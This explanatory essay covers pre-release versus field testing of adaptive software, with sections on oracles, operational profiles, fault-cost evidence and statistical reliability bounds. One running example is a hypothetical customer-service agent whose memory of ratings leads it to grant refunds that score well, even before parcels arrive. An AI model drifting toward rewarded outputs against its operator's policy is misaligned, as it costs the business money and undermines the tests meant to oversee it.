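# Why most testing happens before release, and why that falls short for adaptive systems

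## What is pre-release testing, and what makes a system adaptive?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. Testers have to choose because the range of possible inputs is usually infinite. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, the software profession's standard guide, defines testing as checking a program on a finite set of cases from that range.

Most testing happens before release, the point at which a developer makes a system available to its intended users. Pre-release testing means running the system on chosen inputs in the developer's own setting to find faults or estimate how often the system fails. *Self-Adaptive Testing in the Field* (Silva, Pelliccione and Bertolino, 2023) uses the older names "in-house" and "in-vitro" testing for this, and contrasts it with testing in the field, which takes place after release, in the production environment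 (the live installation that serves real users) or with data from it.

An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after release through its own reconfiguration, learning or stored experience. Users may therefore encounter the system in a different state from the one its developer tested before release. How far the test results still apply depends on what has changed, and the terms for describing this come from the testing of much simpler programs.

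### Testing a program that stays the same

A test case consists of an input, the conditions for running it, and a way of judging the result. For example, a tester might check a program that calculates US income tax. For the 2020 tax year, a married couple filing jointly could claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes, only if their adjusted gross income was $56,844 or less. The tester might enter a couple with an adjusted gross income of $56,845 and expect a credit of zero.

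In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) found that the 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver, an open-source tax program, did not properly check this income limit. This is a fault, meaning a defect in the program. A failure occurs when the program gives a wrong result, which happens only when someone enters a return that the fault affects. Some faults are field-intrinsic, meaning they are inherently hard to find in the developer's own setting, however good the testing.

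The oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) describe it as the difficult part of a test, and the input, program and output as the easier parts. For the couple above, the oracle is a comparison with zero. For an arbitrary taxpayer, the right answer may be unknown, and working it out takes legal and accounting expertise. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues therefore compared pairs of returns. If two taxpayers differ only in age, for instance, the older one should never get the smaller refund. This check can expose an error even if nobody knows what either refund should be. An oracle can also be a person who reads the output, or a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text) that judges the output directly.

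A specification states what the system must do, and testers judge results against it. Mughal and Bilal ask that it be explicit and open to inspection. A documented requirement qualifies, but an instruction to a language model to "decide whether this output is correct" does not, because it doesn't describe any intended behaviour. The tax program's specification comes mostly from outside the software industry, in more than 2,600 pages of statute, or nearly 9,000 pages with the tax authority's regulations and rulings included. Some oracles don't need a specification. For example, a tester can compare this year's program with last year's and flag every difference, though this misses any error that both versions share.

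What remains is the pattern of use. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system meets in use, an idea that *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) credits to the engineer John Musa. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, shows how it fits together with the oracle. Let P(x) be the probability that the next input is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. For a program that never changes, and an oracle that makes no mistakes, the probability of failure on the next input is

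p = Σ P(x) · F(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Suppose the tax program goes wrong only for couples who claim the credit with an income above the limit. If such couples file 2% of the returns at a free tax clinic and 0.1% at a city accountant's, the same program has a failure probability of 2% at the clinic and 0.1% at the accountant's. The figures are invented, but the point is Zhao's: how reliable a program is depends on who uses it and for what.

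The formula also separates the two aims of pre-release testing, which are finding faults and estimating p. To find faults, a tester picks awkward inputs, such as an income one dollar over the limit, however rare they are. To estimate p, a tester has to draw each input about as often as users will supply it, or correct for the difference afterwards. Zhao compares finding faults to driving practice, where the instructor keeps returning to the difficult manoeuvres, and estimation to the driving test.

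### What can change after release

Our tax program computes the same tax from the same figures on its last day of use as on its first. It may save its users' returns, but the saved returns don't affect how it calculates the next one. An adaptive system's output for the same input can change over time, so the system can fail a test in June that it passed in March, or the reverse.

The simplest way for a system to adapt is to change its configuration, using rules to switch components on or off or swap one for another. A cloud platform does this when it adds computing capacity as demand rises. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) describes a controller that turns one "steady-state program" into another. Each program is fixed and suits particular conditions.

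Parameters are the numbers inside a model that are set by training. A system that learns from use keeps adjusting them after release, so nobody can know at release what their values will be a month later. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) classifies automatic learning as a source of uncertainty because the system uses a statistical process to build its knowledge from limited and imperfect data.

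Stored experience can change a system's behaviour even when its parameters stay the same. This matters most for agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks using tools such as databases and web services. An agent may keep a record of earlier tasks and consult it during new ones. It may also write a small program to solve one problem, save it, and reuse it on the next. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a combination of model, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of its steps), any of which can change as the agent gains experience.

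A system adapts at run time when it changes its own configuration, parameters or stored experience while in use. A new version that the provider pushes out is a change from outside. For example, a shop may build an assistant on another company's language model. The provider may later replace the model or alter the filters and routing around it, and Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues point out that third-party components can change without notice to the owner of the larger system. The assistant has not adapted, and the provider may have tested the new model with care, but the shop tested its assistant with the old one. Provider updates therefore raise the same testing problem as run-time adaptation, because the shop's test results describe a combination of parts that is no longer in use.

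Adaptation differs from drift, which is a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in the relation between inputs and right answers. For example, a married person filing separately could not claim the earned income tax credit in 2020 but could in 2021, so the 2020 program may give the wrong answer for a 2021 return even though its code hasn't changed. In the formula above, a new mix of users changes P. A new law changes F because the right answer changes while the system's output stays the same, whereas adaptation changes F by changing the output. In practice, drift and adaptation often occur together because many systems adapt in response to changes in their surroundings.

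### The feedback loop of self-adaptive software

Engineers commonly divide software that reconfigures itself into two parts. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) calls the part that does the work for users the managed system, and the part that adjusts it the managing system. The managing system is designed to meet adaptation goals, usually limits on things like failure rate or cost. It runs a loop of four activities (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (2021) credits the loop's acronym, MAPE, to Kephart and Chess.

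Weyns and Iftikhar illustrate the loop with a health service. Patients' devices send in vital signs, and a medical service analyses them. It then either has a drug service change the medication or, in an emergency, calls an alarm service that sends out staff. Patients can also press a panic button. Several companies offer each of these services, with different failure rates, speeds and prices, all of which can change from day to day. The goal is to keep the average failure rate under a threshold at the lowest cost.

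In the monitoring step, which comes first, the managing system collects the current failure rate, the frequency of panic calls and similar data. It uses them to update the knowledge, which also holds models of the service, its environment and the goals. In the analysis step, it compares the failure rate with the threshold. If the rate is too high, it simulates the available combinations of providers and estimates how often each would fail. Planning turns the chosen combination into a list of actions, such as moving alarm calls from one company to another, and execution applies those actions to the running service. Then the loop starts again. Accounts differ slightly on which step makes the choice. In *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), the planner selects the best option, while *ActivFORMS* places the selection in the analysis step. Many real loops are much simpler,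 and their planning is a single rule that picks an action when some condition holds.

In testing, "monitor" also has a narrower meaning. It refers to a program or procedure that observes a system in use and reports when the system violates a stated property, but does not make repairs.

### A customer-service agent that remembers its ratings

A fictional online shop has a customer-service agent that is allowed to grant refunds and keeps a record of the replies that earned good ratings. Researchers have built agents much like this one, and tests much like those it would face before release.

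*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is such a test. Its retail part has a policy on returns, exchanges and cancellations, a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and 115 tasks. A separate language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The script and the policy together allow one correct outcome: the agent returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database, and tells her the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The oracle is a short program that compares the final database with the expected one and looks for the two figures in the agent's replies. It does not check every policy rule, so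 an agent that broke the policy by returning the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm could still pass.

A language model generates text partly at random, so an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Yao and colleagues therefore ran tasks repeatedly and estimated the chance that all k attempts would succeed. This variation is not adaptation, because every attempt starts from the same agent.

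With a memory, later attempts start from a different agent. Shao and colleagues simulated a service agent that begins with no experience. In each round, one language model writes a customer's request. The agent receives the request along with past successes and failures and the success rate of each available action. It picks an action, perhaps an explanation, an exchange or a refund, and writes a reply. A model in the role of the customer then scores the reply and comments on it, and both score and comment go into the memory before the next request. In their notation,

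θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ),

where θᵢ stands for the agent's parts when it takes up task i, τᵢ for the record of what it did, rᵢ for the feedback it received, and f for the rule that updates the parts. In the shop's agent, f writes only to the memory.

Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel on the day of release. The agent explains the delivery policy and scores 60 out of 100. A week later, it refunds another customer with the same complaint and scores 95. When a third customer sends that complaint, the model's input also includes a record in which refunds score well. The agent may now answer differently, although nobody has changed the code, the model or the policy. Shao and colleagues have measured the harm that can result.

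| Part of the agent | At release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The version that the shop tested | The same, unless the provider replaces it or the shop trains it further |
| Refund policy | Complete, and the basis of the tests | The same, until the shop rewrites it |
| Tools | Order look-up, exchange, refund | The same, plus any that the agent writes for itself |
| Settings | The switching rules and a starting configuration | Whichever configuration the rules select, such as a cheaper model at busy hours |
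| Memory | Empty, with a rule for filling it | Past requests, actions and ratings, and a success rate for each action |

Unlike the health service, the agent's memory loop has no separate managing system. The same model reads the ratings and answers the customers. No one has written down an adaptation goal, such as a maximum failure rate, and the rating serves as the goal instead.

### The two assumptions

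A shop that tests this agent in March and releases it in April must make two assumptions to trust the result. The first is that customers will use the same system the shop tested, with the same model, tools, settings and memory. The second is that the shop knew its requirements when it wrote the tests, so that a pass in March still shows in October that the agent does what the shop wants. Both seem reasonable for a tax program that covers one finished tax year. They seem less safe for the refund agent, because its memory is empty at release and begins to fill with its first customers, and its policy may not cover a loyal customer whose kettle broke the day after the return deadline.

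## Why is most testing done before release?

Testing software before release is a practice much older than language models. In staged development, a common way of organising large software projects in the 1970s, a team writes the requirements, designs the system, codes it, tests it and hands it over. Each stage starts from the finished work of the one before. The team tests late because it needs a program to run, and it stops testing at the handover because its job ends there.

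The V-model draws these stages as a letter V. The left arm runs down from requirements through architecture to detailed design, the code sits at the bottom, and the tests run up the right arm. Each test checks the software against the document opposite it. Unit tests check single components against the detailed design, integration tests check whether the components work together as the architecture specifies, and system and acceptance tests check the whole system against the requirements. The V ends at acceptance, so it doesn't include testing after release. The tests can also be trusted only if the documents they are based on are correct.

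Later methods moved testing earlier still. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a small test, watches it fail, writes just enough code to pass it and then tidies the code. Behaviour-driven development adds scenarios that a customer can read, such as "given an order that arrived ten days ago, when the buyer asks to return it, then the shop refunds the price". Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, point out that both methods assume stable requirements and focus on the period before release. In 2001 Larry Smith named the wider aim of testing earlier "shift-left testing", after the left-hand end of a project timeline. Its advocates worry that testing gets too little time and money when it comes last, and that by then any work built on a design error has been wasted. Some of them test models of the requirements and the design before any program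 exists.

Frequent releases have since blurred the line between before and after release. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Facebook, which was sending out its 1.5-gigabyte program every day in about half an hour. With daily releases, developers can turn a problem that users run into on Monday into a test on Tuesday. This works as long as the program changes only when its developers release something, which isn't true of the shop's agent.

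### Do faults cost more to fix late?

Much of the case for early testing rests on the belief that a fault becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in the system. The software engineer Barry Boehm reported this effect in 1976 and charted it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Menzies and colleagues reproduce two of his charts. In one, fixing a requirements error takes 40 times as much effort during acceptance testing as during the requirements stage. In the other, which draws on large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, the cost of fixing a fault rises about 100-fold before delivery. Boehm's curve for small projects was flatter. He and Victor Basili later called the effect "a major driver" of the industry's emphasis on careful requirements and early checks.

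The usual explanation is that later work builds on the mistake. One wrong sentence in the requirements can lead to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of manual, all of which then need changing.

The evidence is thin for the popular claim that requirements errors cost the most to fix late. In a small survey by Menzies and colleagues, professional developers agreed with this claim more strongly than with any of ten other common rules about software. Nearly every citation of the effect led back to Boehm's book or his related papers. Menzies and colleagues found nine sources with data from real projects, including the four behind Boehm's book, but could not obtain the underlying figures. Some results showed only a small effect. At NASA's Johnson centre, for example, certain non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. A 2004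 report on NASA projects listed nine entries as studies of the effect, but only Boehm's book contained real project data, and four of the others were made-up examples.

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in fields such as banking, medical devices and engineering design. The developers had logged their working time in minutes, the stage in which each fault arose and the stage in which they removed it. To get a time per fault, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test, including the repairs and rechecking, by the number of faults it turned up. These are the median times in minutes:

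| Where the fault arose | Fixed in the first review | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing | Fixed in acceptance testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 | Too few cases |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

The only later stage that stood out statistically was unit testing, where faults from the planning stage took 24 minutes to fix, compared with 8 in a requirements review. This doesn't prove that faults take no longer to fix when found later. The analysis was designed to ignore small differences, and the times varied so widely that the apparent rise for requirements faults could be real or noise. But a 40-fold rise would have turned 13 minutes into almost nine hours, and nine in ten of the requirements faults that survived until system testing took about two hours or less to fix.

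Boehm's curve may still hold for other kinds of projects. The median project in the newer data had six people and lasted two months, and Boehm had found a flatter curve for small projects. All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, a method built around careful logging and early review, and they removed 44% of their faults before coding began. Two of the paper's four authors worked for the institute that developed the method.

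The data also stop before delivery, which is the more serious gap for anyone choosing between testing before and after release. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older reports show costs soaring well before delivery, so flat costs in that period are evidence against the whole curve. That is a fair argument about the curve, but costs may still jump at delivery, because the repair then has to reach every user. At a workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM put the cost of fixing a fault after delivery in large projects at 137 and 117 times the early cost, but they did not supply the data. The jump is probably much smaller for a web service that updates daily than for a device implanted in a patient.

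The cost of a repair is also separate from the cost of the failures before it. The shop can correct a sentence in its agent's instructions in minutes, whether in March or in October, but it may never recover the refunds that the agent wrongly granted in between. Some faults can't be fixed early because they don't exist yet, such as a bad habit that the agent picks up from its ratings in June.

### Control, harm and a date for the decision

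Before release, a tester can start every run from the same point. On τ-bench, for example, a developer can change one instruction, rerun the same tasks and see whether the success rate moves. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) credits evaluation before release with rapid progress in machine learning, because it made models easy to compare. Comparison is harder in live use. If the shop's agent makes fewer mistakes in May than in April, it may have improved, or customers may have brought it easier problems. An A/B test avoids this problem by sending users at random to one of two versions over the same period, but it needs a lot of users, and some of them get the worse version.

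Test tasks also come with answers, which real tasks often lack. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or pilot use. One team's agent helps doctors obtain approval from insurers, and the team learns of the agent's mistakes only through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

The drawback of control is that the tester has to decide in advance what may vary, and users will vary other things. A fixed test also gives developers a target. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Honest developers can produce a weaker form of the same problem just by releasing whichever of many versions scores best.

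Testing before release lets a system fail without hurting anyone. An agent can refund the wrong fictional customer without costing anyone money, and a medical program can misread stored scans without harming a patient. This reason applies just as much to systems that adapt. How much testing it justifies depends on the damage the system could do in its first days of use, and developers can limit that damage in other ways. Pan and colleagues found that some teams released agents to their own staff first, gave the agents read-only access or had an expert approve their actions. In an accompanying survey, 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such restrictions make it safer to leave some testing until after release, although developers learn little from a closely supervised agent about how it would behave alone.

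A company that has ordered software must decide whether to accept it and pay, and a regulator must decide whether to let a device onto the market. Both must decide before the product is in use, when there is no failure data from the field, so they have to rely on tests done before release.

Agreeing on a test in advance also forces the parties to settle what counts as a pass, which can be difficult later. The US news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was racially biased because its false alarm rate was higher for Black defendants. Its developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each racial group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show how two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions when nobody has specified what fairness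 requires.

The need to make a decision explains why a system is tested before release, but not why testing should stop there. A contract for a system like the shop's agent can set a date for a second test as easily as for the first.

### Who can see a system in use?

Testing after release needs records from production, and most researchers can't get them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists information that AI companies don't share, including logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and the results of internal evaluations. Outside researchers can put their own questions to a released model, but those questions may be quite unlike the ones its users ask.

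Companies don't always have a full view either. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, a tool the AI company Anthropic built to study conversations without exposing private details, covered users of Anthropic's own app but not businesses that connected to the model through its programming interface. Those businesses can see their own customers but know little about what happens inside the provider's service. Confidentiality is another obstacle, since 69% of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieve confidential data.

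Some of the necessary records may never exist. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures, operating conditions and amount of use may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. If the shop saves only the conversations that led to complaints, it can't work out a failure rate later because it doesn't know how many other conversations there were. Even complete logs don't contain the right answers. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, point out that for medical predictions the true outcome may arrive late, cost a lot to establish or never become available.

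Lack of access therefore largely explains why academics do most of their testing before release, but it explains less about companies that run their own systems, because they decide what to log.

Publication habits also favour testing before release. A researcher can share a set of test tasks so that others can repeat the experiment, but field data are usually private, and the system may have changed before the paper appears. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies best placed to study released systems have an incentive to play down what they find, because evidence of harm can hurt sales and invite regulation. Their argument rests largely on incentives, though they also cite reporting that companies increasingly keep research findings internal. Vadlamani and colleagues add that competition rewards quick releases and high scores on existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks),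 but gives companies little reason to study how a system behaves over a longer period.

### How large is the imbalance?

Xia and colleagues counted how many published sources on evaluating language-model agents cover evaluation before release, after release or continuously. They searched on 5 June 2024 for sources published since 2022 and later added some newer ones. Of the 134 academic sources, 125 evaluated agents before release, 3 after release and 6 continuously. Of the 27 practitioner sources (tools, frameworks and platforms), 12 covered evaluation before release, 4 after release and 11 continuous evaluation. Xia and colleagues use this gap in coverage to argue for a development process with evaluation throughout.

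These figures count publications and products, so they don't measure how much testing anyone does. A company that constantly monitors its agent but publishes nothing isn't counted, and an evaluation tool counts once however many people use it. The search may also have skewed the results, because its main terms included "benchmark" and "test" but not "monitor" or "production". Better terms would probably shrink the academic imbalance but seem unlikely to remove it. The practitioner figures are less reliable, because a handful of extra sources could change them noticeably.

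Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. The companies' work increasingly concentrated on testing and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use. But Strauss and colleagues used a language model and keyword searches to sort the papers by subject, so a laboratory experiment on medical advice could count as research on AI in use even if no patient saw the system.

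*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) reviewed 84 papers from 2023 to 2025. Technical measures appeared in 83% of them, and economic and human-centred measures in 30% each. The count doesn't show when evaluators took these measurements, but it is consistent with most testing happening before release, because it is hard to find out whether an agent saves money or helps people without letting people use it.

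In practice, 15 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed between April and November 2025 had no benchmark set for their agent. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and production monitoring. Among 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluated agents already in use, 74% had people check the outputs.

The interviews suggest that many of these teams wanted a better test before release but found it too hard to build. In regulated fields with no public data, some spent months collecting and labelling examples. One supplier of voice agents adapted its tools and dialogue to each client, so a test for one client was little use for the next. These findings give reason to doubt that the academic literature describes what companies do, but they don't establish that companies do most of their testing after release. The interviews covered only teams willing to talk, many of them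 from the researchers' own professional networks, and a team without a benchmark may still have asked experts to try its agent before release.

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after release. They cite an October 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which Muralidharan and colleagues examined the public approval documents of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023. The documents included a performance study from before approval for 487 devices (70%) and a prospective study for surveillance after approval for 62 (9%).

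Dolin and colleagues' wording is broader than the original finding because "plan" covers more than a prospective study, which collects new data from a set date onwards. A manufacturer may also monitor its device without mentioning it in the public document. For both reasons, more than 9% of devices could be under some form of surveillance.

The market described in the review has since grown considerably. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a 2026 report on a radiology news site, reports 1,357 authorised devices, only three of which had been tested for whether they improve patients' health. For nearly all the others, then, even the evidence from before release does not show whether patients do better.

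Reports of problems after release are fairly rare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found that 5.8% of them had been recalled and 5.2% had reports of adverse events. Both rates are lower than those for other devices cleared through the same route. The AI devices may be safer, but a lack of follow-up after release would also lead to few reports.

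## What has to stay the same for a test result to hold in use?

When nobody monitors a system after release, its developer has to infer from earlier tests how it behaves in use. The inference may be a logical argument that the system does what people need or a statistical one about how rarely it fails. Both depend on assumptions about the system and its surroundings, and the test checks only some of them.

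### The specification and the world around it

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the logical version in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). A requirement, R, is a condition that people want to hold in the world, and S is the specification of the program meant to bring it about. The domain knowledge, K, is what the developers know or assume about the world around the program. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that a specification must tell programmers enough to build the program without knowing anything more about its surroundings. Whatever else the developers rely on has to go into K. Their argument is then

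S, K ⊢ R,

which means that if S and K are both true, R must be true as well.

Suppose R is the shop's requirement that customers get a refund for a returned item only if the shop has the item back. The agent can't see into the warehouse, so under S it grants the refund only when the database marks the parcel as received. Meeting S is enough to meet R if K is true, where K is the assumption that warehouse staff mark a parcel as received only after opening it and finding the item inside.

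In September the warehouse is short of staff and starts marking parcels as they come off the van. Customers who send back empty boxes now get refunds. The agent still meets S and would pass all its March tests again, but R has failed because K is no longer true. If no customer had sent back an empty box, R would still have held by luck, but the shop could no longer have relied on the argument to expect that.

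Running the agent on test inputs checks S. Someone has to visit the warehouse to check K, and a visit in March doesn't show what happens there in September. If the agent adapts, S can fail too. For example, if good ratings lead the agent to grant refunds before parcels arrive, the shop loses money even though the warehouse staff do everything right. The shop may also have left something out of S from the start.

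### How many tests without a failure?

Few developers can show that a program never fails, so they often settle for showing that it fails rarely. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the operational profile and the program handles all of them correctly. If its failure probability were p, it would pass a single test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When that number is very small, a program as bad as p would probably have failed at least once, so the tester can reject the idea that this one is so bad. For 95% confidence, the tester sets α = 0.05 and asks for

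(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001, the tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure, and to claim it is below 0.0001, 29,956. For a small probability p, the number of tests is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4,740 tests in total to support the 0.001 claim.

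τ-bench has 115 retail tasks, which is few by this standard. Passing each task once would show only that an agent fails less than about 2.6% of the time, and only for a shop whose customers resemble the benchmark's.

The 95% describes the test procedure. A program with a failure probability of 0.001 or more would pass all 2,995 tests at most 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular program is good enough, which also depends on how likely the program was to be good enough before the test.

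The calculation has four premises: the program stays the same, the test profile matches the profile in use, the inputs are independent, and the oracle detects every failure.

### What happens when a premise fails?

Consider the profile first. Suppose the shop's agent fails on 0.0001 of ordinary returns (type A) and on 0.05 of orders paid for partly with a gift card (type B). While type B makes up 1% of use, the overall failure probability is

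0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006.

Then the shop promotes its gift cards and type B rises to 20% of use:

0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.20 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0101.

Failures are now almost 17 times as common, although the agent handles each type of order just as well as before. A claim made in March that the failure rate was below 0.001 was correct then, but the rate is now ten times that limit.

The March test would have given little warning, because 2,995 inputs drawn from the March profile include only about 30 of type B. An agent that fails on 5% of type B inputs has roughly a one in five chance of handling all 30 without a failure.

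A tester can guard against this by keeping a separate count for each type. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) do this for autonomous vehicles in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*. If a class of inputs has passed all t of its tests, they estimate its failure probability as 1/(2 + t), then weight each class by its share of use. For the shop, 2,965 clean tests of type A and 30 of type B give an overall estimate of about 0.0006 at the March mix and 0.0065 at the new one. The estimate rises tenfold before anyone has seen a failure, and bringing it back down would take about 500 more clean tests of type B. Since type B really fails 5% of the time, running that many tests would almost certainly expose the problem.

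Haensel and colleagues propose updating the mix with data from the whole fleet and running extra tests whenever the estimated risk passes a limit. Their method works only if the tester has identified the relevant types, so it can't help with a kind of input that nobody thought to count separately. It also assumes that the tested part of the vehicle stays the same after release, and testers must repeat the process for each new software version.

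Another precaution is to make the test harder than real use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, point out that if difficult inputs make up a larger share of the test than of real use, the failure rate in the test will be at least as high as the rate in use. If a shop knew in advance that gift-card orders were the difficult ones, it could make them 20% of its test when they were only 1% of real orders, and the test would not underestimate its failure rate.

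Independence fails when tests resemble each other too closely. Suppose the shop makes its 2,995 test conversations by rewording 300 originals about ten times each. If the agent nearly always passes all versions of an original or fails all of them, the shop has in effect run only 300 tests, which support a bound of about 0.01 instead of 0.001.

Records from real use can have the same weakness, since a month of driving in dry weather mostly provides evidence about dry weather. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated the lowest confidence in a car's hazard classifier compatible with an assessor's stated beliefs. When they allowed for some doubt about independence, this confidence rose at first as failure-free runs accumulated, then fell towards zero. A very long clean run may just mean that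 easy conditions have persisted. This is a worst-case result, not a forecast, but it is a good reason to check what conditions a long record covers.

An oracle that misses failures at random weakens the claim in proportion to the share it misses. If it misses half of them, 2,995 passes support a bound of about 0.002. Misses that follow a pattern are worse. For example, no number of passes on τ-bench can show how often an agent returns an item without the customer's confirmation, because the benchmark's oracle doesn't detect that failure.

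Sometimes the right answer is hard to establish even afterwards. If a safety monitor brakes a car and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, but the answer depends on their simulation. They also found that failure logs that don't separate false alarms from missed hazards can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

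### A program that keeps changing

Suppose the operational profile is accurate, the uses are independent and the oracle is reliable, but the program changes after every k uses. Each version then has at most k uses of direct evidence, so even with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure per use is about 3/k at best.

If the shop handles 500 conversations a day and revises its agent every week, each version gets 3,500 conversations, which can support a bound of about 0.0009. After two years without a failure, the shop has a record of 364,000 conversations. That record would give an unchanged agent a bound of about 0.000008, but the shop's current version still has 0.0009 at best. If the agent writes to its memory after every conversation, k is 1 and the bound is 0.95, so the record provides practically no evidence about the current version.

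The agent and its memory can be treated as one fixed program, rather than a new program each time the agent saves a record, because the code that updates the memory doesn't change. But then the input is the whole history of conversations so far, and the tester has to sample histories. To show a failure probability below 0.001 at the 5,000th conversation, the shop would need 2,995 separate histories of 5,000 conversations each, or about 15 million conversations, most of them run only to fill the memory.

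Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, make the same point about programs whose failure probability varies over time. For each moment of interest, a tester would have to put the system into a random state suited to that moment and give it random inputs. Language models can simulate the customers, which makes 15 million conversations expensive but possible. The simulated customers would also have to give the same ratings as real ones, because the ratings shape the memory.

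### When failures must be extremely rare

The 3/p rule limits what testing can show even about a program that never changes. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered software that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so someone testing a single copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see one failure. Running more copies at once would shorten the wait to about 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000.

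Such requirements are less excessive than they sound. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the limit for civil aircraft of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying.

Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed faults as they appeared. Reliability growth models use the record of past failures and repairs to predict how reliable a program will be after its latest repair. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs. In the first program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed six faults. By extrapolation, they would have had to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one would have taken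 about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it prevents fewer failures. In the command-and-control system they analysed, testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

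They also approached the problem from the other side, asking what someone with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify a 50% chance that the next thousand will also be free of failure, and the same confidence in a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free observation. Stronger prior beliefs would shorten the test, but someone would have to justify them. An observer who gives a 50% chance to a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must have more or less believed that before the test.

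The formula for clean tests requires an autonomous car to drive 275 million miles without a death before one can say with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the average US driver. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) cite this figure from earlier research in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The simulated miles would be more than enough if each counted as a road mile, but that depends on how well the simulator reproduces traffic, weather and sensors, so the doubt is about the profile rather than the number of tests.

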